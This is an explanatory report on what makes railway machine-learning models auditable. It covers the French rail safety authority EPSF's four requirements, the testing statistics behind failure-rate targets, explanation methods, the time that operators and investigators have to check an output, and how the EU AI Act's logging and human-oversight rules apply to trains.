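# Auditing machine learning in railway safety: what operators and analysts need in order to check a model's output

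## Machine learning in railway safety and the people who check it

In machine learning, a program works out its own settings from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Railway companies and their suppliers are developing it for two kinds of work. Some systems advise a person. For example, a system might scan pictures of the rails for early cracks and propose a repair. Others take over a task that a person does today, such as reading trackside signals on a train without a driver. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), of the train manufacturer Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways have so far used machine learning only for work that is not safety-critical, because the industry's standards are so strict.

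Before that changes, safety authorities want people to be able to check such a system's output, either while it is running or after something has gone wrong. A system is auditable if people with suitable skills and tools can critically examine its output. Auditability depends on the software, who is checking the output, and how much time they have.

### Written rules and learned parameters

EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note by the French rail safety authority (Établissement Public de Sécurité Ferroviaire), describes conventional software, which authorities already know how to approve, as a set of rules written out by engineers. For a program that reads trackside light signals through a camera at the front of a train, the rules might be to find a panel of a certain shape, measure the colour of the lit lamp, and report "stop" if it is red. Reviewers could then check the rules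 for gaps and the code for mistakes. If the rules are complete and the computer executes them correctly, the output will be what the designers expected.

A learned model has rules too, but they contain parameters, numbers that determine the result and that no person chooses. In supervised learning, the usual method for images, people collect pictures and label each one with the right answer. A training program runs the model on a picture, compares the output with the label and adjusts the parameters if the two differ. *FRSign*, a dataset that the French research institute IRT SystemX made for signal recognition, has more than 100,000 images of six types of French signal, labelled with the signal's position and combination of lights. After training, engineers fix the parameters and install the resulting inference model on the train, where it turns each new camera image into an output such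 as "stop" or "proceed".

A machine learning model can report "proceed" at a red lamp even when every line of its code is correct, because its parameters give the wrong result for that image. EPSF traces such errors to three causes. The model's structure may be too simple to follow the real boundary between clear signals and all others. The training images may leave out situations that the train will meet. Training may also have settled on parameter values that are better than any close to them but not the best available, which is a known weakness of deep neural networks. A model can also become less accurate without being changed, for instance when the railway introduces a new design of signal gantry or a workshop fits a windscreen with a different tint in front of the camera.

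Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, compare the role of training data to that of binary code in a classical system, because so much of a model's behaviour comes from the data. An engineer can check whether a conventional database holds every signal in an area, but not whether a dataset holds every possible picture of a signal, in every light and behind every obstruction, so engineers must rely on statistical sampling instead. They can therefore demonstrate the model's safety only for stated conditions of speed, light, weather and type of line, which together make up its scope of use.

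The usual methods of software assurance also work poorly for machine learning. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) discusses three of them. Assessors normally trace each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils, but no one can say which requirement a given parameter serves. They measure how much of the code the tests have exercised, but in a typical learned model a single random image exercises most of it, so high coverage means little. They also read the code, but a learned model's code reveals almost nothing about what the model will do. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, mentions artificial intelligence but does not yet give guidance on how to use or certify it.

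The German research project KI-LOK combines conventional and learned software in one train. Its researchers built a formal mathematical model of the conventional steering system for shunting, the movement of vehicles within a yard, and checked its safety by computer. According to *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), the system was safe if the learned perception component gave correct results, but the proof did not cover whether that component interpreted camera images correctly.

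### Why driverless metros did not raise the question

*Machine learning algorithm in railway safety critical applications*, a paper by EPSF staff (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues), notes that driverless trains have run on the Port Island Line in Kobe and the VAL in Lille since the 1980s. A dedicated communication system links train and track, and conventional on-board software acts on the data it receives, so these metros need no camera to read signals. *Artificial Intelligence in Railway Transport* (Bešinović, De Donato and colleagues, 2022) excludes today's driverless trains from its definition of artificial intelligence because they follow pre-defined rules and a schedule and do not learn.

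This arrangement requires someone to equip the whole line and keep it closed to everything else. Some main lines, especially high-speed ones, already send signals into the cab. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, write that doing this across the entire network would cost too much, which leaves drivers on secondary lines reading lamps and boards by eye. An automated train running on those lines as they are must do the same, and must also cope with level crossings, animals and fallen trees, which a metro in a tunnel rarely meets. Thomas and Conrad conclude that safety engineers can reuse only some of the metro's safety objectives, because the metro runs in a protected environment.

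### Two kinds of error, and the confidence score

A missed detection is a hazard or defect that was present but that the model did not report. A false alarm is a report of a hazard or defect that was not there. Engineers call these false negatives and false positives, but for signals the meaning of those terms depends on what the model is looking for. Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) count a report of a "track-free" signal that is not there as a false positive, and warn that the train could then ignore a stop signal and collide. In terms of the hazard, this is a missed detection, because the model did not report the stop signal that was there.

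Developers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. A model that reports "stop" at any hint of red will miss fewer stop signals but brake for more tail lamps and advertisements. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals, so false alarms matter too. Missed detections, however, are much harder for an operator to check. A false alarm puts something on the screen that the operator can question, but a missed detection does not, and EPSF assumes that the operator cannot exercise critical judgement in that case.

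How much an error matters also depends on how the train responds to the output. EPSF imagines an obstacle detector with six possible outputs: nothing, human, animal, tree, rock and smoke. The train brakes hard for both a tree and a rock, so confusing the two does no harm. It accelerates for smoke to avoid stopping beside a fire, so if the model mistook a person for smoke, the train would speed up towards them.

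Railways tolerate very low rates of error. Under the strictest of the four safety integrity levels, SIL 4, a function may fail dangerously less than once in a hundred million hours. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare this with the 80–99% accuracy that learned models typically aim for. The units differ, but roughly speaking, if a train passes a signal every three minutes, a model that is right 99 times in 100 would misread one about every five hours. Not every misreading is dangerous, and a model need not work alone. Still, Alecu and colleagues (2022), in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, found that performance fell far short of the safety objectives in their railway and automotive examples. Specialists also disagree on the target. Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless trains, considers it acceptable for the perception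 functions it studied to fail once in every hundred times they are needed.

Many models attach a confidence score to each output, for example 0.97 for "stop". It is natural to take this as a 97% chance of being right, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that outputs with that score are right 97 times in 100. Andéol and colleagues therefore work out the uncertainty separately, with a method called conformal prediction. They apply it to the box that a model draws around a signal in the image. They take labelled signals that played no part in training and measure by how much each predicted box fell short of the true one. Then they pick a margin that would have been enough for the share they want. With 99 signals and an accepted failure rate of 10%, it is the 90th smallest shortfall. They add this margin to every new box. If $Y$ is the true box, $C(X)$ the enlarged box for image $X$ and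 $\alpha$ the accepted failure rate, the guarantee is

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds on average over many images, not for any particular image, and only if conditions in service resemble those in the calibration images. The box-by-box version also covers only signals that the model has found, because a signal it missed has no box to enlarge.

### Local explanations

A local explanation describes why a model gave one particular output, which a confidence score does not do. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Four kinds of local explanation are the most common in railway work and in the wider literature.

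A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues show a photograph that a model classified as a train, with the strongest colour over the bogie, the frame that carries the wheels. In an image of a signal, a reader would worry if the strongest colour lay on the mast or the sky instead of the lit lamp.

Feature scores suit models that work on a list of measurements, such as a component's temperature, current or age. Each measurement gets a score for how far it pushed a particular output up or down. A maintenance specialist can then see, for instance, that a fault warning depends almost entirely on one sensor.

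A counterfactual describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have reported "stop" if the lower lamp had been brighter. The comparison is more useful the closer the altered case is to the real one. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) note in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that researchers are still working out how best to measure that closeness.

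The last kind shows similar past cases alongside the present one. For example, an operator might see three earlier images that resemble the current one, along with what the signal actually showed in each.

McDermid and colleagues give a medical example of what such methods add to an accuracy figure. Two neural networks predicted when intensive-care patients could come off a ventilator, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. Importance scores showed that one network gave weight to age and gender while the other gave them almost none, and that the slightly less accurate network agreed better with clinical knowledge.

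All this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually determined the output. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues caution that explanation methods applied after training give a representation of the model's reasoning, "not the reality", and that for now the only safe course is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a decision tree. McDermid and colleagues would accept a complex model in some uses if its explanations can support the analysis of incidents afterwards, because simple models are less powerful and may do the job worse. Their position seems more practical for reading signals from camera images, though the investigator would still need to check the explanation.

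### Who checks, and how long they have

Operators examine a model's outputs as they use them, while trains are running, and analysis teams review them after an event or during an audit. Boucault and colleagues distinguish the two situations by the time available. With enough time, a railway company can bring in several people with different skills and, if needed, an outside specialist. Under time pressure, one person or a small team has to judge with the tools at hand whether the output is accurate, inaccurate or doubtful. Operators risk both overreliance, which is accepting automated advice when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

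The driver has the least time to check a model's output. At 160 km/h a train covers about 44 metres a second, so it passes a signal nine seconds after the signal comes into view at 400 metres. A remote operator, who supervises or drives the train from a control room, has the same time minus the delay of the video link. Drivers can do little about many obstacles even without a model to check. Thomas and Conrad cite research in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions in good visibility. The importance scores for the ventilator networks took one to two minutes to produce on a modest computer, which is too slow to be of use in a cab. McDermid and colleagues doubt that car drivers would benefit much from even an instant explanation.

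A signaller sets routes and signals for a stretch of line; in North America, a dispatcher authorises train movements. Either may have between seconds and several minutes to decide, depending on how close the next train is. Unlike the driver, they can also hold a train at a red signal while they find out more, though this causes delay.

Analysts at a monitoring desk watch alerts from sensors on many trains or along many miles of track. They typically have minutes to assess an alert while the train keeps moving, and several other alerts may be waiting. Maintenance specialists deal with slower faults, such as a growing crack or a point machine (the motor that moves the switch rails) that draws too much current. They often have hours or days, sometimes weeks, and can send someone out to measure the part. That measurement is an independent check on the system's output because it does not share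 the system's data, software or faults.

Accident investigations can take months. In France, railway companies analyse the events that concern them, and a separate bureau, BEA-TT, investigates the most serious. EPSF collects more than 20,000 reports a year from the whole country and draws lessons from them for everyone.

As the national safety authority, EPSF also authorises systems before they enter service. The authorisation covers a complete vehicle or fixed installation rather than the inference model alone, and the applicant must show that the whole, including the model, does not lower the safety of the railway. EPSF then monitors the system in operation through audits and event reports, and its auditability requirement takes effect at this stage.

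Anyone who examines an incident afterwards depends on what the train recorded. An event recorder, like an aircraft's black box, is a protected device that stores data such as speed and braking. Trains with the European control system carry a version called the juridical recording unit. An investigator can use this data to establish that a train passed a signal at a certain speed without braking, but can't see what the camera sent to the model at that moment unless someone arranged to store the images too.

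## The French rail safety authority's auditability requirement

The auditability requirement comes from an EPSF note dated 23 October 2023 on the conditions under which EPSF could authorise a train or fixed installation that contains a learned model. An internal working group wrote the note. In the foreword, the group calls the text an initial collection of thoughts and states that EPSF "has no expertise in the field of machine learning". The group consulted people who had that expertise, including a university laboratory in Compiègne, staff of the national railway company SNCF, and the certification team of DEEL, a research project on dependable and explainable machine learning. The group hoped to start a discussion between specialists in machine learning and railway safety.

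EPSF's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023) is called a "doctrine" in the French original, the authority's usual word for its guidance to the sector, and a "note" in the English text. EPSF writes that it cannot authorise these systems unless they meet certain requirements, though it says some of the requirements probably need more research first. In 2023 neither the French national rules nor the interoperability specifications contained any requirement on machine learning. The European Union's AI Act, which has its own rules on records and human oversight, followed in 2024. The note is not law, but it shows applicants what the authority expects to ask.

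### Models that act and models that advise

EPSF sets different conditions for models that take over a task and models that advise a person. A model that takes over a task plays a direct part in a safety function, and no person routinely looks at its output before the train acts on it. It may supply one piece of information, such as the meaning of a signal, to a conventional program that makes the decision, or it may make the decision itself. EPSF leaves models that make the decision themselves to later study.

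How much accuracy the applicant must prove depends on how the model is used. For a model that acts directly, the applicant must establish a maximum probability for every kind of wrong output that could lead to a hazard, which EPSF calls guaranteed accuracy. For a model that advises, EPSF asks at a minimum for the expected accuracy and the scope of use, because it counts on the operator to catch errors. To make this possible, the French text requires the results to be explainable to the operator, which is a demand on the designer. The English text differs slightly in requiring that the operator be able to interpret the results, which sounds more like a demand on the operator.

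Here, an output is accurate if it matches what the designers expect and arrives in time to be useful. A correct "stop" that reaches the brakes too late is therefore inaccurate. The time an operator spends checking an output counts toward the same limit, so a thorough check can delay good advice until it is useless.

### Four requirements

EPSF wants the subsystem that contains the model to be certifiable, reproducible and auditable. It turns these three demands into four requirements:

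- R1: The applicant must be able to determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output, within a stated scope of use.
- R2: A monitoring process must make sure that the subsystem keeps this accuracy over time.
- R3: After an incident or accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the subsystem did.
- R4: The people who use or analyse the output must have the skills and tools to examine it critically.

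R1 and R2 together make the subsystem certifiable, meaning the applicant can rely on it in the safety case for the whole train or installation. R3 makes it reproducible, and R4 makes it auditable.

R2 exists because a fixed model can lose accuracy as the equipment or the railway around it changes. EPSF asks whether anyone can monitor the railway continuously for such changes, and whether the certification needs a periodic review. R2 also conflicts with R3, because investigators want a fixed model so they can reproduce an event, but a fixed model cannot adapt when the railway changes. The solution is to retrain the model periodically and install it as a new version. Each version would need its own evidence of accuracy, and the train would have to record which version it was running.

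### How much testing R1 would take

European Regulation 402/2013 sets out a common method for assessing railway risks. Applicants can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised standards, comparing the system with a similar one proven in the same conditions, or estimating the risk explicitly. EPSF describes explicit estimation as the route for innovations with no established practice or comparable system in service, and learned perception fits that description.

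The regulation also sets numerical targets. If the failure of a function could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the applicant need not reduce the risk further once the probability of failure is as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a critical accident, which is less severe, the figure is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

How many tests would show that a system meets such a target? EPSF leaves this open as its question Q1.4, but elementary statistics gives a minimum. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

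$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand hours without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three per thousand hours. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 30 million hours without a failure. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single train.

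A fleet can accumulate the required hours faster. About 15,000 trains run in France every day, according to EPSF's *Contrat d’objectifs & de performance*, the contract that the authority signed with the French state in March 2026. If each train ran the model for two hours a day, the fleet would collect 30 million hours in less than three years, but 3 billion hours would still take about 270 years. A single failure during that time would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Strictly speaking, the count of hours would also have to restart from zero if the model were retrained.

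Testing a model on stored images is faster than testing it on trains, but it requires a very large number of images. If a train passes a signal every three minutes and every misreading counts as a failure, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one misreading in 20 billion signals. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the model would have to read 60 billion independent, labelled examples without an error. The *FRSign* dataset of French signals has a little over 100,000 images.

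These figures are a worst case because they assume the model alone must meet the target. EPSF states that the demonstration covers the entire system, in which other sensors or an independent controller may catch the model's errors. The regulation also accepts a less strict target if the applicant shows that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. For reading signals, the existing level is presumably what human drivers achieve. That could make the target much easier to reach, but the applicant would need good data on how often drivers misread signals, and EPSF provides none.

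Boucault and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally prove a learned model's accuracy with current techniques, so they assume that the safety case will be partly statistical. In 2023 EPSF asked how designers could show that a model suits its function, and the 2024 paper adds a test of whether the output rests on the correct characteristics of the input. Explanations are therefore useful before authorisation as well as after an accident. For example, a heatmap centred on the mast instead of the lamp would give a reviewer reason to distrust even a high test score. Such explanations can reveal a weakness that the test images missed, but they cannot supply the failure rate needed for R1.

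### Why an audit needs a frozen model and recorded inputs

After an accident, investigators first need to know whether the model gave a wrong output. To find out, they have to rerun the subsystem in the same state and on the same input. EPSF therefore asks, for now, that developers stop the learning process before the model enters service, and that the train record the input data in a robust black-box-type device. EPSF says the train should keep the recording for a sufficient period but does not specify how long.

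The applicant must also choose at which stage to record the image, and justify the choice. A camera image is usually prepared before the model receives it, for example by cropping it or adjusting its brightness. If the train stores only the prepared image, the team can rerun the model but cannot see whether the preparation cut the signal out of the picture. If it stores only the raw image, the team must be able to repeat the preparation exactly. Storing both would avoid these problems but take more space.

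EPSF asks whether freezing the model is necessary and sufficient for reproducibility (Q3.1). It is probably not strictly necessary, because engineers could reproduce the output of a model that kept learning if they saved its parameters after every change, although the accuracy shown under R1 would then no longer apply to it. Freezing is probably not sufficient either, because some models follow an object over several images, and replaying their output requires the earlier images as well as the current one.

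R4 depends on R3 because the tools that produce local explanations need the model and input that produced the original output. To find a counterfactual, for example, a program alters the image slightly, runs the model again and looks for a change in the output. If the railway company has replaced the model since the accident, the explanation will describe the new model, and if nobody kept the image, the program cannot produce an explanation at all. EPSF puts the replay first, to establish whether the output was wrong, and then the audit, to look for the cause.

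An investigator judging an operator's decision later will need a record of what was on the screen, including any confidence score or explanation. The operator in service does not need one, since the model and the image are available at the time. EPSF touches on record-keeping when it asks how to store the relevant "data/decisions" securely (Q3.3).

### Three situations in which people judge an output

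EPSF distinguishes three situations for R4, which must be worked out separately for each (the French verb is *décliner*).

In later analysis, a team that specialises in learning from safety events, or in maintenance, examines why the model gave a particular result. Later analysis also covers a railway company's routine monitoring and EPSF's own audits. The team has time and may include a machine learning specialist. EPSF expects the people responsible at the railway companies, at BEA-TT and in its own offices to be able to understand the model's choice in the case at hand.

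This is a lot to expect of an authority that says it lacks expertise in the subject. EPSF's *Rapport d'activité 2025* reports a staff of 106, whose work ranges from brakes to train drivers' licences. Outside experts can help, but the people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it. An authority that relied on them would still need someone able to question their account.

In the immediate analysis, shortly after an accident or incident, a team must determine whether the model played a part and whether it poses a serious and imminent risk. If so, the railway must suspend all identical subsystems. The team must quickly reach a conclusion, or at least say whether it suspects the model.

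The decision can affect the whole fleet because identical subsystems share the same parameters. A frozen model that misreads a signal will probably make the same mistake on every train that uses it when given the same image, whereas one driver's mistake is little evidence about other drivers. Running a copy of the model on the same image on another computer can help narrow down the cause. If the copy gives the correct output, the fault probably lies in that one train's hardware. If it repeats the error, the team needs to look at the image. A smear on the lens would point to a local problem, but a clear picture of an ordinary signal would be a reason to stop the fleet.

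Railways already make such urgent decisions about conventional equipment. EPSF reports that one of its inspections in 2025 found electrical insulation below the critical threshold, which put several level crossings at risk of malfunction. The infrastructure manager stopped the trains until it had guards at the crossings, then found and repaired the fault. The inspectors could compare a measured value with a known limit. A team that suspects a learned model has no such limit, because one wrong output could come from an excellent model that rarely fails or from a bad one that will soon fail again. EPSF does not say how strong the suspicion must be before trains stop. What can replace the model also matters. Guards could take over at the level crossings, but a railway that has run without drivers for years may not have enough drivers to call on.

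EPSF requires each operator who uses the model's output while trains are running to be able to judge it critically in a short time, so it is not enough for a control room to have one expert on the day shift. To make this possible, the note calls for four things: training on how the algorithm works and where its limits lie, with practice on any explanation tools; outputs that the operator can understand; other means to confirm or reject an output; and measures to remind operators that the system can be wrong even though it performs well. The last is easy to overlook. Operators see fewer errors when a model is better, so there seems to be less reason to check its output.

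This situation does not arise on a train that acts on the model's output without human involvement. R4 then applies only after an event or during an audit, and safety during the journey depends on R1 and R2.

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes a related distinction between explanations for people who use a system in operation and explanations for people who analyse it later. Immediate analysis after an accident falls somewhere between the two, because the team is looking back at an event, as an investigator does, but has to decide almost as fast as an operator. EPSF lists the agency's December 2021 concept paper among its references.

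### Training, self-assessment and independent tools

EPSF attaches three questions to R4 and asks them for each of the three situations.

Q4.1 concerns the training that analysis teams and operators need to understand and judge a particular output. EPSF outlines an answer for operators in the list above but does not specify training hours, methods or a way to test the result.

Q4.2 asks whether the subsystem could detect by itself that it is outside its normal operating conditions, for example in thick fog or poor light. Conventional software can easily compare the train's speed and position with the limits in the authorisation, and a light meter can detect darkness. It is much harder to recognise a situation that nobody thought to list, such as a new type of signal. If the model that reads the signal also performs this check, using the same camera, the conditions that cause it to misread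 the signal may also cause the check to fail.

The wording affects how strict the answer has to be. In English, EPSF asks whether the subsystem could make the assessment "autonomously and reliably". The French version uses *sure*, which can also mean "safe", and Boucault and colleagues write "safely". If the self-assessment is a safety function, it needs its own demonstrated failure rate, and R1's arithmetic also applies to it.

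Q4.3 asks whether people need reliable tools that are independent of the subsystem, and if so, which ones. The question seems odd at first because EPSF, in its discussion of models that advise, already assumes that the operator has means of judgement independent of the subsystem, and adds that the railway must provide other ways to confirm or refute an output. One way to reconcile the two passages is to assume that some means of checking always exists, even if it is only looking out of the window or telephoning a colleague, and to read Q4.3 as asking whether this is good enough or whether the railway must supply something designed for the purpose.

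The assumption holds better for some jobs than for others. A maintenance specialist who doubts a report of a crack can have the rail measured. A driver who doubts a cab display can look at the signal, if it is in view and not hidden by the same fog that obscured the camera's view. A remote operator may see the line only through the camera that feeds the model. The operator can then offer a second opinion, but it is not an independent check because it relies on the same images as the model.

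Boucault and colleagues also tightened the standard of independence. In 2023 they required the tools to be independent of the subsystem that contains the model, but in the 2024 paper they require them to be "unrelated to machine learning algorithms". A second neural network from another supplier, with its own camera, could meet the earlier requirement but not the later one. There is a good argument for the stricter version, because two networks trained on similar pictures may fail on the same unusual signal. It would also rule out some checks that work well in practice, a drawback the 2024 paper does not discuss.

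### Accurate, not accurate, or in doubt

Boucault and colleagues replace the three situations with two, based on the time available. They let people who are short of time judge an output accurate, not accurate or in doubt. The third option is a useful addition to the 2023 note, which asks only for a critical judgement, because an operator who had to accept or reject every output would often be guessing.

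The paper does not specify what an operator should do when in doubt, and the answer depends on the job. A signaller can usually hold the train, and a maintenance specialist can order a measurement. A driver would naturally brake, but stopping is the dangerous choice in the authority's example of smoke beside the track. A railway company that adopts the three verdicts would need to assign an action to each in advance, because the operator will not have time to work one out.

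Sorting by time also groups the operator in service with the team that carries out an immediate analysis. Both have to decide quickly, but if they are in doubt, the operator may delay one train, while the team may have to stop every train with the same model or let them all run with a fault that has already contributed to an accident. The 2023 division into three situations is better on this point because it ties the quick analysis to the decision that follows from it.

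### Missed detections

None of these verdicts applies to a missed detection, which EPSF concedes the operator cannot judge. This weakens the distinction between guaranteed and expected accuracy. EPSF can accept a lower standard of proof for a model that advises because a person checks its output before a decision is made, but nobody checks for missed detections. If the railway relies on the model to find cracks, a missed crack goes unrepaired just as it would in a fully automatic system. It would be more consistent to require guaranteed accuracy on missed detections in both advisory and automatic use, and to accept expected accuracy only for errors that an operator can see. EPSF does not draw this conclusion, but R1 would allow it, because it requires a separate accuracy level for each output.

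One of two partial remedies is the self-assessment in Q4.2. If the system alerted the operator when poor visibility was impairing it, the operator would know not to treat a lack of detections as a sign that nothing was wrong. This would help in fog and darkness, but not if the model missed a crack in a clear image.

Analysts can also look for missed detections afterwards. They could check a random sample of the images in which the model found nothing. If they examined 3,000 images and found no missed crack, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one missed crack per thousand images. But if only one image in 10,000 shows a crack, the sample probably contained none, and the analysts would learn nothing about how well the model detects cracks. They would learn more by starting from cracks that inspectors found by another method and looking up what the model reported at those places. For this,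 the railway must keep the model's inputs and outputs from ordinary days as well as from the minutes before an accident, whereas R3, as EPSF words it, covers incidents and accidents.

### Developments since 2023

EPSF appears not to have published a second version of the note. The 2024 conference paper repeats the four requirements and most of the questions. Boucault and colleagues end it by saying that research on explainable artificial intelligence and railway development projects may provide some answers. None of the three questions under R4 has an official answer yet.

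The authority's contract with the state, which runs to 2030, commits it to writing new doctrines, updating existing ones and publishing position notes on particular technologies. In the same document, EPSF warns that excessive dependence on algorithms can leave people without the training and skills they need and lead to critical errors, a risk that bears directly on R4. In 2023 it had treated training mainly as something operators need before they can judge a model, but here it recognises that using the model may weaken those skills. A maintenance specialist who has stopped looking for cracks because the system finds them will gradually get worse at telling when the system is wrong.

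In 2025 EPSF also tested a generative AI model for office work, using the European specification for train control and signalling. EPSF reports that the answers became 3% more relevant when staff added background documents, 9% when they reworded the instructions and 11% when they added information to help with tables and diagrams. The answers were still incomplete, and they were often categorical where the real position was more nuanced. The authority concluded that, as it stood, only experts in the subject could use the tool. Although a text generator has little in common with a signal reader, staff ran into the same difficulty that R4 addresses, because they could judge an answer only if they already knew the regulation well enough to check it without the tool.

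The targets behind R1 may also come up for discussion. The European Commission is preparing a mandate to revise all five common safety methods now in force, including Regulation 402/2013. EPSF expects the revision to focus partly on the management of staff skills and the analysis of risk when a railway makes a change.

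## European law on records, human oversight and staff competence

Two bodies of European law address many of the same topics as EPSF's note. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has detailed rules on logs, human oversight and training, but very few of them apply directly to trains. Railway safety law applies to every main-line railway company and already requires independent risk assessment and competent staff, though its drafters did not have learned models in mind.

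### How the AI Act reaches railways

Most duties in the Act concern "high-risk" systems and apply to the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a signal reader, these would typically be the train manufacturer and the railway company. The Act's term for both is "operator", but in this report an operator is still the person who uses the output.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers safety components of products that fall under the European laws listed in Annex I, if the product must pass a third-party assessment. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.

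Annex I has two sections. The Act applies in full, or nearly so, to products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B contains mostly transport laws, including the rail interoperability directive, 2016/797, which artificialintelligenceact.eu lists as point 17. Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 reprinted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. These articles classify systems, allow trials, amend other laws and provide for transition and review. None of them requires a manufacturer to build in logs or a railway company to train its staff.

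The other requirements can affect railways through Article 106, which adds a paragraph to the interoperability directive. According to the text in DATUREX's *Amendment to Directive (EU) 2016/797*, the European Commission must take Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it adopts certain later rules on AI safety components. These rules are the technical specifications for interoperability, which trains and fixed installations must meet, and the acts that set the specifications' objectives. Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) includes requirements on logs, information for users and human oversight.

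This route has several gaps. The duty falls on the Commission, which must only "take into account" the requirements and can therefore adapt or omit any of them. Article 106 does not cover Article 26, on the deployer's staff, because Article 26 is in Section 3. The Act also does not amend the separate railway safety directive, 2016/798, under which the rules on risk assessment and staff competence now fall. The interoperability directive does not cover metros or trams.

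Annex III does not fill these gaps, because its entry on critical infrastructure does not list rail. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* summarises the entry, which covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities such as water and gas. The entry is easy to misread because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from Directive 2022/2557, which does include railways among essential services. A system that controls road barriers at a level crossing might count as road traffic management, but that is a strained reading. Annex III is more likely to apply to a railway company as an employer, for example if it uses AI to evaluate its drivers' performance.

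### Which systems count as safety components

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, amended the Act in July 2026. The Act now defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or the non-safety aspects of user assistance do not qualify.

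A signal reader that can brake the train clearly meets this definition. A program that looks for cracks in pictures of the rails is harder to classify. Its supplier might say it only assists maintenance staff, but a missed crack could derail a train, and the Parliament and Council specify that a system qualifies despite the exception for assistance if its failure would endanger health and safety. But software that runs in an office may not be a component of the track or the train, and Article 6(1) would then not cover it, no matter how serious its errors.

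Guidance on such cases is still provisional. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and even the final version will not be binding, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The consultation closed on 23 June, about two weeks before the legislators signed the new definition, so the Commission will presumably need to revise the guidelines on this point.

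### The two dates

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The Parliament and Council set 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex I. Only the second date concerns trains and signalling, and only because Article 6(1) will then begin to classify some railway systems as high-risk. Train manufacturers will not face the duties that apply to medical device manufacturers from that day unless the Commission has written them into rail law.

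Article 106 has applied since 27 July 2026 but sets no deadline. The arrangement for machinery is firmer. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, alongside rail, but also ordered the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For rail, the Parliament and Council say only that the sectoral laws will incorporate the requirements "in due course".

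### What the high-risk articles would demand of a railway subsystem

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations, monitor the system in use and follow its performance after sale. For a signal reader, the logs might record the time, the output, the model version and any warning of poor visibility. The article does not generally require the system to store its inputs. It mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the data that led to a match. EPSF's R3 requires that errors can be replayed, but a train could comply with Article 12 without keeping the camera images investigators would need to do this.

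Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's tested accuracy, what could reduce it, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a provider need not supply heatmaps or other local explanations if users can interpret the output without them. The instructions are written for the railway company, which would still have to turn them into guidance a driver or signaller can use.

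Article 14 comes closest to EPSF's R4. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards overreliance;
- interpret the output correctly;
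- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A maintenance specialist could do all this, given a suitable display and enough time. A driver could perhaps override the output but would hardly have time to interpret it. The last item also needs care, because a train halted beside a fire is not in a safe state. Article 14 requires that people remain aware of automation bias, which is a weaker requirement than showing that they catch errors. Experiments are needed to test whether awareness makes a difference.

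Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For a train that acts without human involvement, the Commission could therefore require a remote supervisor who watches for general signs of failure. It could also follow EPSF and rely mainly on proof of accuracy.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because even a well-trained analyst may be unable to act on an error in time if stopping a train requires a manager's consent. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months may be too short to find missed detections, since an inspector could discover a crack long after the model first missed it.

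### AI literacy after the amendments

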